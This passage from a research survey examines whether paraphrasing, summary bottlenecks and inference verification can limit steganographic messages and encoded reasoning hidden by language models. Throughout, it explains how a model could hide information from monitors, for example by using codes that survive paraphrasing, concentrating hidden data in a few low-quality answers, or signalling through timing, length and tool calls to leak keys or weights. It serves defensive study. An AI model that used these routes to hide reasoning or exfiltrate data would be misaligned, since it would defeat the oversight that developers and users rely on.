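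Dimgba and Williams tested a more limited form of adaptation. Over four rounds, their adversary learned whether each message had arrived and could switch only to others in a fixed catalog. Switching to a different kind of message increased the number of bits recovered, but with 48 answers the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Randomizing the rewriter gave no lasting advantage.

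None of the studies described here tests a claim like the one at the start of this section. Roger and Greenblatt measured capacity and quality, but their senders didn't learn to get past the paraphraser. Dineen and colleagues' agents did learn, but they had only four possible secrets, so a message could carry at most 2 bits. The researchers also didn't look for the most information that could get through at a fixed level of quality. No one appears to have trained a strong sender against a weaker, trusted paraphraser and reported bits per kilobyte for a range of training budgets and quality limits.

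Most of the other tests haven't been run either. Several studies have confirmed that their messages get through when the paraphraser is off, but none has worked through the other warning signs. Anwar and colleagues measured the steganographic gap on ciphers and deliberately trained codes, but not on a leading model's reasoning in normal use. Training with one paraphraser and deploying with another is still only a proposal. The easiest experiment would be to repeat the 2023 evaluation with decoders trained on paraphrased answers. It would need no new senders and could show whether the original decoders missed anything.

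## What does information theory prove about hiding and removing messages?

A test can show that one code got past a paraphraser, but it can't show that every other code would fail. Information theorists have proved limits that cover all codes, including ones nobody has thought of, by modeling the sender and warden as players in a game.

### A game with two limits

*Steganalysis and Game Equilibria* (Ettinger, 1998) describes a zero-sum game between someone hiding data and someone attacking it. The hider tries to maximize the amount of information that can be reliably stored, and the attacker tries to minimize it, within a distortion limit. Without that limit, the attacker could delete everything. The solution changes form at a critical level of distortion.

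In the same year, *Information theoretic analysis of steganography* (O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger, 1998) identified an error-correcting code as the hider's best strategy and data compression as the attacker's.

The link to compression comes from the warden's two aims. Willie has to deliver a text Y that stays close to Alice's text X, and he wants Y to reveal as little as possible about X. Someone designing a lossy compressor has the same problem, since they want to keep as few bits about X as possible and still rebuild something close to it. The smallest number of bits that will do is the rate-distortion function:

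R(D) = min I(X; Y), over all ways of producing Y with average distortion d(X, Y) ≤ D.

For a string of fair coin flips in which up to 10% may be reproduced incorrectly, R is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits per flip, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p.

### The hiding-capacity theorem

O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, turned the game into a capacity theorem. Alice starts with an original text S (the letter stood for meaning earlier) and changes it into X to hide her message. Willie changes X into Y, and Bob tries to read the message from Y. K is whatever Alice and Bob share and Willie lacks, such as a secret key. As Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, restate it, the capacity per symbol of text is

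C = max min [I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K)].

U is the codeword Alice picks to represent her message. The maximum is over Alice's rules for choosing U and X, given S and K, that keep the average distortion d₁(S, X) at or below her limit D₁. The minimum is over Willie's rules for turning X into Y that keep the average distortion d₂(X, Y) at or below his limit D₂.

The second term is subtracted because Alice has to work around an original text that Bob may not have. Suppose Bob can tell 1,024 codewords apart after Willie's changes, which is 10 bits. Alice can't use each codeword for a different message, because most of them would require too many changes to the original. If she needs 16 codewords per message to be fairly sure that one requires few enough changes, she can choose from only 1,024/16 = 64 messages, or 6 bits. The first term in the brackets corresponds to the 10 bits and the second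 to the 4 bits she gives up.

If Alice sends at a rate below C, she and Bob can make the chance of a decoding error as small as they like by using a long enough text, whichever allowed attack Willie chooses. Above C, Willie has an attack that prevents this.

For a worked example, take a text with 1,000 places where either of two wordings would do, and suppose the original uses each wording half the time. Alice and Willie may each change 10% of the choices. If Bob has the original text, the formula reduces to

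C = H(D₁ ⋆ D₂) − H(D₂), where D₁ ⋆ D₂ = D₁(1 − D₂) + D₂(1 − D₁).

Huo and Xiang (2026) quote this result from the 2003 theorem in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*. D₁ ⋆ D₂, the chance that a choice differs from the original after both players have acted, is 0.18 here. H(0.18) is about 0.680 and H(0.1) about 0.469, so C is 0.211 bits per choice, or 211 bits for the whole text.

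If Bob doesn't have the original, the capacity falls to 138 bits, according to a formula in Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography*. Alice's best strategy is then to leave 64% of the places unchanged and make all her changes in the rest. The table gives the same calculations for other cases, in bits per 1,000 choices.

| Sender | No warden | Warden may change 10% | Warden may change 40% |
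|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the text freely | 1,000 | 531 | 29 |
| May change 10%, and the receiver has the original | 469 | 211 | 11 |
| May change 10%, and the receiver lacks the original | 469 | 138 | 6 |

A language model belongs in the first row because it writes its own text and has no original to stay close to. Wang and Moulin show that such a sender's capacity equals the rate-distortion function of ordinary text at the warden's distortion limit. The capacity is the same even if the sender's texts must have exactly the same distribution as ordinary text, so that no statistical test could reveal the message.

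If Willie has to preserve only the meaning, his best attack closes the surface channel and leaves the meaning channel untouched, which agrees with the earlier entropy calculation.

### When can the warden win?

In the binary game, capacity is zero only if Alice may change nothing or Willie may change half the choices.

More generally, if Alice can write whatever she likes, her capacity is zero only if Willie may deliver a text that doesn't depend on hers. A single standard text would have to be an acceptable substitute for anything she wrote. If Willie knows the question and can answer it well enough alone, his own answer would qualify, but then Alice's answer wasn't needed. In every other case, the text Willie delivers has to vary with the text he received, and Alice can use that variation to get some information through.

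Zhang and colleagues' theorem on removing watermarks is consistent with this, because it lets the attacker change the meaning.

Huo and Xiang extend the game by adding a second limit, on how much each player may change the meaning. In one example, the vocabulary has only two words, which differ in meaning. A warden who may change half the words can erase the hidden message entirely. If he may not change any meanings, he can't change any words, and Alice can send 469 bits per 1,000 words if she may alter 10% of them. The capacity is positive because of the limit on the warden, and no improvement in his technique would reduce it.

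### Limits on average and limits in every case

Cohen and Lapidoth, in *The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, solved a version for signals such as sound. The original is a long list of numbers from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ², and distortion is the average squared change. Both players must stay within their limits every time. The capacity is

C = max ½ log₂(1 + b · c / D₂), where b = D₁ − (A − σ² − D₁)²/(4σ²) and c = 1 − D₂/A.

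The maximum is over A, the average squared size of the numbers Alice sends. She can adjust A by scaling the original up or down, but this uses some of her distortion limit. The part left for the message is b. Willie's best attack is to multiply every number by c and add random noise with variance c · D₂, which distorts the signal the way an ideal lossy compressor would.

If σ² = 1 and D₁ = D₂ = 0.1, the best A is about 1.12 and the capacity is about 0.47 bits per number. The capacity would be 0.5 if Willie could only add noise independent of the signal. Compression is therefore a better attack than noise alone, but only slightly in this case. Capacity reaches zero only when D₂ is at least (σ + √D₁)², or about 1.73. At that point Willie is allowed to replace even the strongest signal Alice can send with zeros.

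Cohen and Lapidoth prove that the capacity falls to zero if the limits apply only on average. An average limit lets Willie use his whole distortion allowance on a few signals. With A = 1.1, he can replace one signal in eleven with zeros and leave the other ten untouched, for an average distortion of exactly 0.1. No code can recover a message from a signal he has replaced with zeros, so the failure rate can't approach zero, as any achievable positive rate would require.

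But ten signals in eleven arrive intact, which is too many for anyone trying to stop a leak. With error correction across many signals, Alice would lose only about an eleventh of her transmission rate. "Zero capacity" in this result means that no single signal can be perfectly reliable, not that little information gets through.

The sender can use the same trick. If a developer checks only average quality, as Roger and Greenblatt did, a model could write a few bad answers full of hidden information and leave the rest clean. A claim about paraphrasing should therefore set a limit on the damage to each text, or at least to all but a stated fraction of texts.

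The 2003 theorem also uses average limits, but its capacity is positive, and Liu and Li explain why. The theorem assumes a memoryless attack, in which Willie applies the same random rule to each symbol separately. Over a long text the actual distortion is then close to the average, so he can't concentrate his allowed distortion in one text. A paraphraser doesn't fit this assumption because it reads the whole text before rewriting it.

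### Do the assumptions fit language?

The theorem assumes that both players know the distribution of ordinary texts. This knowledge can help the warden a great deal. In an example from Cohen and Lapidoth, every number in the original is either +σ or −σ. A warden who knows this can erase every small change by rounding each number he receives to the nearer of the two. If Alice's distortion limit is 1% of σ², she can send at most 0.08 bits per number, compared with about half a bit when the original follows a bell curve. A paraphraser that imposes one house style does something similar.

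The simplest version of the theorem also assumes that each symbol is independent of the others, which is false of words. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Pearlman, 2009) gives a general formula that covers sources and attacks whose statistics change over time, so independence isn't essential. But someone has to supply the distribution before any such formula can produce a number.

Language models have made this easier for the sender. Wang and Moulin considered it highly impractical to build large codes by sampling ordinary texts, because the distribution of such texts is complicated. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which gives the sender an explicit distribution to sample from. The developer is worse off, because they need the distribution of what the model would write if it were hiding nothing. The suspected model may be the only source for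 that distribution, and if it habitually uses a code, its probabilities already include the code.

Capacity also describes very long texts. Liu and Li derive bounds for a single short use, without assuming that Bob knows which attack Willie chose. Suppose Alice always stays within her distortion limit and sends one of L messages, and the delivered text always provides i bits of evidence for the right codeword, after subtracting the cost of fitting the original. If the attack is known, the chance of error is at most

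1 − 1/(1 + L · 2⁻ⁱ).

For a 10-bit message and 20 bits of evidence, the bound is about 0.1%. If Willie might use any of 100 different attacks, it is 100 times as large, or about 10%. Such bounds guarantee that a good code exists, which is useful to a sender. A developer needs a guarantee that every code fails, and for short texts that is harder to get. A message above capacity can also do harm even if it is unreliable, since a one-bit signal that is right 90% of the time may be enough.

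For paraphrasing, the most important assumption is that the warden, Willie, can compute the best attack. Alice commits to her method first, and Willie responds knowing everything except the key. Cohen and Lapidoth call it critical that the attack may depend on the encoder. Roger and Greenblatt assumed the same order of moves in a less extreme form. A trusted paraphraser doesn't know the code and may be too weak to find the best attack on it.

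The best sender can get C bits per symbol past the best warden, so C is a lower bound on what she can get past any real paraphraser that stays within the distortion limit. She may get much more past a paraphraser that is worse than the best warden. The theorem can prove that a paraphraser leaks, but not that it leaks as little as possible.

Cohen and Lapidoth note that compression isn't the best attack for some originals, including bell-curve signals whose successive values depend on each other. Successive words also depend on each other, so a developer can't assume that the best compressor is also the best paraphraser.

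Developers may be better placed than Willie to find the secret key. Wang and Moulin point out that a warden who knows a fixed code can decode the message and remove it precisely. In encoded reasoning, the key is an association stored in the model's weights, which the developer has. Extracting the key from the weights is a problem for interpretability research, not information theory.

### Why there is no agreed distance between meanings

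All these results depend on the distortion measures d₁ and d₂. Squared error is a crude but usable measure for images, but counting changed words fails badly for text, because adding "not" counts as a smaller change than a good paraphrase.

Huo and Xiang avoid the problem by assuming that every wording belongs to exactly one class of synonyms, and that sender and receiver agree on the classes in advance. Natural language doesn't divide into such classes. "Twelve years" is close in meaning to "just over a decade", which is close to "about a decade", which is close to "ten years". If each neighboring pair counts as synonymous, "twelve years" and "ten years" must belong to the same class. Otherwise, the boundary between classes is arbitrary.

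Their classes also show that putting a code in the meaning is not always better for the sender, because it can reduce her capacity even though the code survives paraphrasing. In an approximate calculation with three symbols, two of them synonyms, capacity drops from 0.298 bits per symbol to between 0.187 and 0.266 because she can no longer signal by choosing between the synonyms.

They leave the measure of semantic distortion open but suggest that a neural network's internal representation of the content could approximate it. Perry and colleagues use this kind of measure when they limit embedding distance. It gives a definite number, but two texts can be close in the embedding even if they differ in one digit of a loan applicant's expenses. An adaptive sender could also search for trivial differences that greatly change the network's representation. A paraphraser limited by that measure would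 have to leave those differences in place.

A deeper difficulty is that the right distance measure depends on what the reader needs, just as the line between meaning and wording does. The theorem also adds up distortion symbol by symbol, but one wrong word can ruin an argument that could survive a hundred other changes.

The hiding capacity of English is undefined without an agreed measure of how much a rewrite changes a text. The capacity could range from zero under a loose enough measure to the full entropy of the text under one so strict that no rewriting is allowed. A developer can still choose a measure for one task, such as requiring certain facts to stay the same, and prove a result under that measure. Randomized smoothing has the same limitation, since its proof covers a Euclidean distance that doesn't match what people notice in pictures.

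### A bound without probabilities

Shportko takes a different approach that needs no distribution of ordinary texts. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, while a million random letters have high complexity. Write M₁ for the original text, P for the payload, M₂ for the text with the payload hidden in it, and n for the combined length of the two texts. The claimed theorem is that if M₁ and M₂ have the same meaning, then

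K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n).

The last term is an error that grows no faster than the logarithm of n. If this were right, hiding a message would always make a text more complex by roughly the length of the message, and a detector could in principle look for the increase.

However, the proof has a gap. It counts two texts as having the same meaning if a short program can produce either one from the same description. Any two texts pass this test, because the description can contain both. The proof then assumes that someone could recover the description, and so the original text, from M₂ alone, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

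A weaker statement does hold. If the meaning can be worked out from the text, M₂ must be at least about as complex as its meaning and an unrelated payload together. But the original's wording also had some complexity, which the payload can replace. If a text has 500 bits of meaning and 300 bits of arbitrary wording, Alice can replace that wording with 300 bits of encrypted message, and the total is still 800. Wang and Moulin's codes do this systematically. Their texts have the same distribution as ordinary ones, so they can't be more complex on average.

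Shportko also acknowledges that no program can compute K for every text, that the constants inside the O(log n) term may be large, and that sameness of meaning in natural language is fuzzy. The error term matters for short messages. Each passage in the accompanying experiment hid at most 18 bits, while the logarithm of a length of several thousand bits is about 13 before multiplying by an unknown constant.

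Shportko used a practical substitute for K, a score based on how surprising a text is to one language model relative to a related one. The score averaged 1.65 for 300 texts with hidden messages and 1.34 after paraphrasing. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the score didn't fall in 37% of the pairs, so it would be an unreliable detector for single texts. The study also compared the texts with their paraphrases, not with the original texts, so it doesn't show that hiding the message caused the higher score.

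### Carried information and saved computation

In the hiding game, the message is random and Bob knows nothing about it beforehand. In encoded reasoning, by contrast, the model derives the hidden step from the question, and it still has the question when it reads that step.

Suppose the question Q includes the number 8,633, and an intermediate result R is that 8,633 = 89 × 97. The number determines its factors, so H(R | Q) = 0. Anyone who has the question gains no Shannon information from R, however long the factorization took. For a number hundreds of digits long, the entropy would still be zero, but being given the factors could save more computation than anyone could carry out. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure this saving either, because a short program can print the factors of a given number and the definition doesn't count how long the program runs.

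This can make an entropy bound misleading. If a developer runs a model without randomness, each question always produces the same text. The entropy of the answer given the question is then zero, and so is the earlier bound on what can survive a perfect paraphraser, I(M; A′ | Q) ≤ H(S | Q), where S is the meaning. The bound is correct, because a model that always answers a question with the same text can't pass on a random message. But the text could still contain disguised intermediate results that the model reads back and uses. Anwar and colleagues' steganographic gap avoids this problem because it measures usefulness rather than bits.

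Tests with random strings are still relevant to encoded reasoning, because a paraphraser can't treat a string differently based on where it came from unless it can recognize the string. If an intermediate result looks random to everyone involved, sending it through the paraphraser takes about as much capacity as sending a random string of the same length.

A strict limit on the number of hidden bits also limits how much they can help. Suppose a message can carry only a choice among four standard openings, which is 2 bits. A model that didn't receive the opening could pick one at random and be right a quarter of the time. So if the hidden bits let it solve 80% of a set of problems, guessing them would let it solve at least 20%. In general, k bits can multiply the success rate by at most 2ᵏ.

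This limit is meaningful for 2 bits, but it weakens quickly as the number of bits grows. A chain of thought with 20 steps and 2 hidden bits per step carries 40 hidden bits, and 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. A developer would need a limit of a few bits on the whole chain to rule out a large benefit from encoded reasoning this way.

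## Can compressing or regenerating the reasoning guarantee a limit?

A developer can strictly limit hidden information by building a bottleneck into the system. One component reduces the model's text to a short summary, and another writes the delivered text from that summary without seeing the original. Anything the model hid in its text can then reach the reader only if it fits in the summary.

Write M for the hidden message, X for the model's original text, Z for the summary and A′ for the delivered text. If A′ depends on X only through Z, then

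I(M; A′) ≤ I(M; Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ k,

where 2ᵏ is the number of different summaries the system allows. The first step is the data-processing inequality, by which working on Z any further can't add information about M. The second holds because nobody can learn more from the summary than its own entropy, and the third because a choice among 2ᵏ options has at most k bits of entropy.

The earlier bound for a perfect paraphraser had the same form, but it depended on the entropy of the answer's meaning, which nobody knows how to measure. For this limit, the developer only has to count the possible summaries. The limit applies to every code, even if the untrusted model writes the summary.

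The component that writes the delivered text should be a trusted model, or else see only material that the reader may see. If the secret is in a customer's file and this component can read the file, it could leak the secret by itself, even with nothing hidden in the summary. The component can make random choices, as long as the untrusted model can't influence them.

### A choice among 16 plans

Suppose a developer lists 16 standard ways to approach a math problem. The strong model reasons without restriction, then outputs a number from 1 to 16. A trusted model writes the solution using only that number and the question. The reader can learn at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of any message the strong model encodes. If the strong model can also decline to answer, there are 17 options and the limit is 4.1 bits. If the strong model used the 16 options to leak information about a 128-bit encryption key,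 the reader's chance of guessing the key would rise from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹²⁴.

If the summary is instead free text of exactly 500 characters, and each can be any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, k is 500 × log₂ 95, or about 3,285 bits. This limit is still valid but too high to be useful, because the complete math answers that Roger and Greenblatt measured had an entropy of only 521 bits. Requiring the summary to be ordinary English would reduce what it could carry, but proving by how much would mean counting the summaries that qualify.

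In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, about 2 bits of hidden information per answer got through a paraphraser that kept whole paragraphs of explanation. To guarantee a limit of 2 bits, a summarizer would have to choose from only four possible summaries.

A form with fixed fields is a compromise. If it has a choice of 16 methods, three yes-or-no boxes and a five-point confidence rating, the limit is 4 + 3 + 2.3 = 9.3 bits. Numeric fields raise the limit quickly, since one that accepts any whole number up to a million adds 20 bits.

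The limit also caps how much the strong model can help, because k bits can multiply a success rate by at most 2ᵏ. If the trusted model solves 1% of a set of problems unaided, a 4-bit hint can raise that to at most 16%, and reaching 80% would take at least 6.3 bits. Where answers are easy to check, the developer can skip the hint and have the trusted model try all 16 plans. This takes up to 16 times the computation, but nothing from the strong model reaches the reader. A list of plans helps least with problems whose solution no one would have listed, which are the problems where a strong model is most valuable.

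### What the proposals cost

The most drastic compression is to remove the reasoning entirely. When Zhou and May tested this on three recent open-weight models, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Developers have to accept this loss only if they are worried about encoded reasoning. If they are worried about a receiver outside the organisation, they can let the model reason as usual and withhold the reasoning text, so that only the final answer can carry a message.

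Rewriting free text more aggressively also damages its content, as Anwar and colleagues found in the loan experiment, and it doesn't buy a guarantee.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes restricting messages between AI agents to a fixed schema (a form with defined fields), which a deterministic program then turns into text. The lowest usefulness score was 0.886 in synthetic tests, but 0.434 in tests with open models and a broader range of tasks. The second figure is probably closer to what a developer would see. The paper also warns that a good average score can hide a rise in policy violations or a lower task completion rate.

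*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) applies the counting argument to images that an agent sends out. An agent could hide a message in an image's average brightness, so the monitor rounds the brightness to one of B levels, which leaves at most log₂ B bits per image. That is 3 bits with eight levels and 1 bit with two. The designers tested 15 ways of hiding data, including this one, and measured no remaining capacity for the other 14. Those zeros are in one respect weaker than the 3-bit limit, because they apply only to the encoders tested, while the limit covers any code that uses average brightness.

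*Hand and Brain* (Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that having a small trusted model remake some of a stronger model's choices reduced the hidden information from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision on a synthetic task. The paper measured this low capacity but did not prove that it must stay that low.

### Routes around the bottleneck

The inequality limits only what passes through the summary. Computer scientists have worried about the other routes since Lampson asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. If the customer restricts the form of the bill, this leaks a few bits or tens of bits.

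Getting to zero requires the customer to determine the bill, which Lampson calls masking. Companies buy supplies this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the order. The equivalent for text is to have a trusted model write the whole answer from the question alone. That makes k zero, but the strong model then contributes nothing.

Lampson also describes channels that nobody intended for communication. A program can vary how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed. The signal is noisy, but error correction can get a message through unless the effect is zero.

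Language models have similar routes:

- Timing: if answers take between 1 and 64 seconds and the receiver can tell the seconds apart, the delay can carry 6 bits, more than the choice of plan. The monitor for agents' outgoing messages deals with this by releasing messages at a constant rate, which delays them.
- Length: if the rewritten text is as long as the original, and the original can have anything from 1 to 1,024 words, its length can carry 10 bits. The length has to depend only on the summary, or else count toward k.
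- Tool calls: an agent that searches the web, runs programs or edits files sends out text each time. A limit on its written answers has no effect on its search queries.
- Other outputs: file names, error messages, images and refusals can all vary with the hidden message.

If each answer can carry k bits, n answers can carry at most nk bits. This holds even if the receiver chooses each question after reading the previous answers, because each new summary still has only 2ᵏ possible values. With 4 bits per answer, a sender could deliver a 128-bit key in 32 answers.

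A developer therefore needs to limit the total number of bits sent as well as the number in each message. The monitor keeps a running estimate of how many bits have gone to each destination and limits the rate. It deliberately overestimates, which is safer than underestimating, but a harmless attachment or random identifier can then use up the allowance.

### Checking outputs against the expected computation

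A limit is also possible without rewriting the text, if the threat is someone tampering with the model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over the server that runs a model. The attacker wants to steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it, by hiding them in ordinary answers to users.

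A language model uses random numbers to pick each token. If those numbers come from a recorded seed, anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. An attacker who picks different tokens to encode a message will cause mismatches.

In the proposed system, a log records every input, output and seed. A separate verification server then uses trusted code to check a random sample of the answers. The server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it.

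The match isn't perfect even on an honest server. Computers round their intermediate results, and the order in which they add numbers can change with the server's workload. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them. The verifier therefore has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. If it accepts N_t tokens at position t, an attacker who wants to avoid detection can send at most

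Σ log₂ N_t bits.

A position with only one acceptable token carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. At that rate, a 500-token answer has about 10 such positions and can carry about 10 bits if each has two acceptable tokens. With no verification and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, every position could carry up to about 17 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit close to this one for attackers who have little time to search for answers with extra open positions and whose receivers don't know the seed. (Another of their theorems is meant to be stricter, but its formula as printed gives 0.86 bits per token for the same figures instead of about 0.02, so it probably contains an error.)

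The system was tested on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5%. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a system with about a terabyte of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The reported false-alarm rate is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions.

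The limit assumes that the attacker can't use side channels such as timing, though they may control users' prompts, the seeds and everything the server sends. It also assumes that the verification code and the log are trustworthy, that the attacker can't predict which answers the verifier will check, and that every output corresponds to a recorded input. The numbers are also partly empirical, because the theorems turn a count of acceptable tokens into a limit on leakage, and the counts came from ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions.

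They also say that the scheme doesn't cover a model whose intended behavior is to reveal its weights. The same gap applies to encoded reasoning, because a model that learned a code in training would write the same coded text on the verification server, and every token would match. Verification limits what a tampered server can add to the model's text, so a developer who distrusts the model itself would still need the bottleneck.

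### How few bits are safe?

Half a percent of a terabyte a day is 5 gigabytes. That is slow for stealing the weights but enough to send about 300 million 128-bit keys each day. The table compares how much text a sender would need for secrets of different sizes, using Roger and Greenblatt's measured 3 bits per kilobyte in one column and the proved limit of 4 bits per answer in the other.

| Secret | Size | Text needed at 3 bits per kilobyte | Answers needed at 4 bits each |
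|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no signal | 1 bit | A third of a kilobyte | 1 |
| Encryption key | 128 bits | 43 kilobytes | 32 |
| Compressed file of 1 megabyte | 8 million bits | 2.7 gigabytes | 2 million |
| Weights of a 1-terabyte model | 8 trillion bits | 2.7 petabytes | 2 trillion |

Leaking the weights would take more than seven years at a terabyte of text a day. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a stolen model may no longer be valuable after months or years, so a slow enough leak of the weights may not matter. Leaking the key takes only about 7,000 words of text. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information has leaked from those that fail only if information leaks at a high enough continuous rate. A limit in bits per kilobyte is therefore much more useful for protecting the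 weights than for protecting the key.

In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense tried to set general limits on leakage in its criteria for evaluating secure computer systems. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* covers any channel that a program can use to pass on information in violation of a system's security policy. It classes rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. It considers rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit channels faster than one bit every ten seconds. The guideline accepts some leakage because slowing these channels often slows the computer for legitimate users too.

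By that standard, 3 bits per kilobyte isn't obviously low. A model that writes 100 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, produces 0.4 kilobytes per second and could leak 1.2 bits per second. A thousand copies running at once could leak 1,200 bits per second.

A later government guide, collected in *The Rainbow Books*, concedes that no specific policy justified the thresholds of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. It argues that the limit should depend on what the system protects, and gives two examples. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops and has a channel that leaks 10,000 bits per second. An hour of leaking would release about 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total, and the guide calls this threat negligible. In the second, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each last one eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under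 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

The second example suggests a general rule that leaking a secret should take longer than the secret stays useful. For a 128-bit key that changes once a day, the limit is about 0.0015 bits per second. At 3 bits per kilobyte, the model could write only 43 kilobytes a day. Changing the key every hour would allow 24 times as much text, and may be easier than improving the paraphraser. The developer would also want a margin, because someone who has half the bits of a 128-bit key has only 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try.

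### Short messages

Because capacity is a long-run rate, it can be misleading for a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a channel that sends its first bit in 1 tick of a clock, its second in 2 ticks, its third in 4, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the long-run rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) → 0.

The channel delivers 4 bits perfectly in the first 15 ticks, even though its capacity is zero. Another of their channels, also with zero capacity, sends 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

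They propose adding a "small message criterion", which sets how long a message the system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. A developer might require that no receiver can learn a chosen yes-or-no fact with more than 60% accuracy within a day. The earlier paraphraser, which flips 40% of choices, would fail this requirement because a sender can repeat the bit to raise the receiver's accuracy above 60%.

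*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that for capable agents, even a correct limit on leaked bits may be a poor guide to harm. Lampson's customer can still limit the leak to the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. There is no reason to expect an ordinary program to use that capacity for the most damaging part of the data, but an agent that can reason about consequences might. If the sender and receiver both understand which fact matters most, such as whether a borrower is likely to default, they don't need to use any bits to agree on what to send, and one bit may do most of the damage that the full record could.

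According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if the developer can also show that the sender isn't strategic, that the two parties have no common understanding of which fact to send, or that the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact. A paraphraser could achieve only the last of these, and doing so can be very hard. If one person in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, the entropy of that fact is about 0.08 bits. From a channel below this limit, the receiver could still learn that some people are much more likely than others to have the diagnosis.

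The note is theoretical and includes no experiments of its own. It applies most clearly when two agents, or an agent and an outsider, can act on a signal. It applies less to encoded reasoning, because a few hidden bits can't replace a long calculation. Where a single bit could do serious harm, Schroeder de Witt suggests designing the system to limit the damage from a successful signal. For example, a developer could require independent approval before an agent transfers money or changes important code, so that a hidden signal alone couldn't trigger either action.
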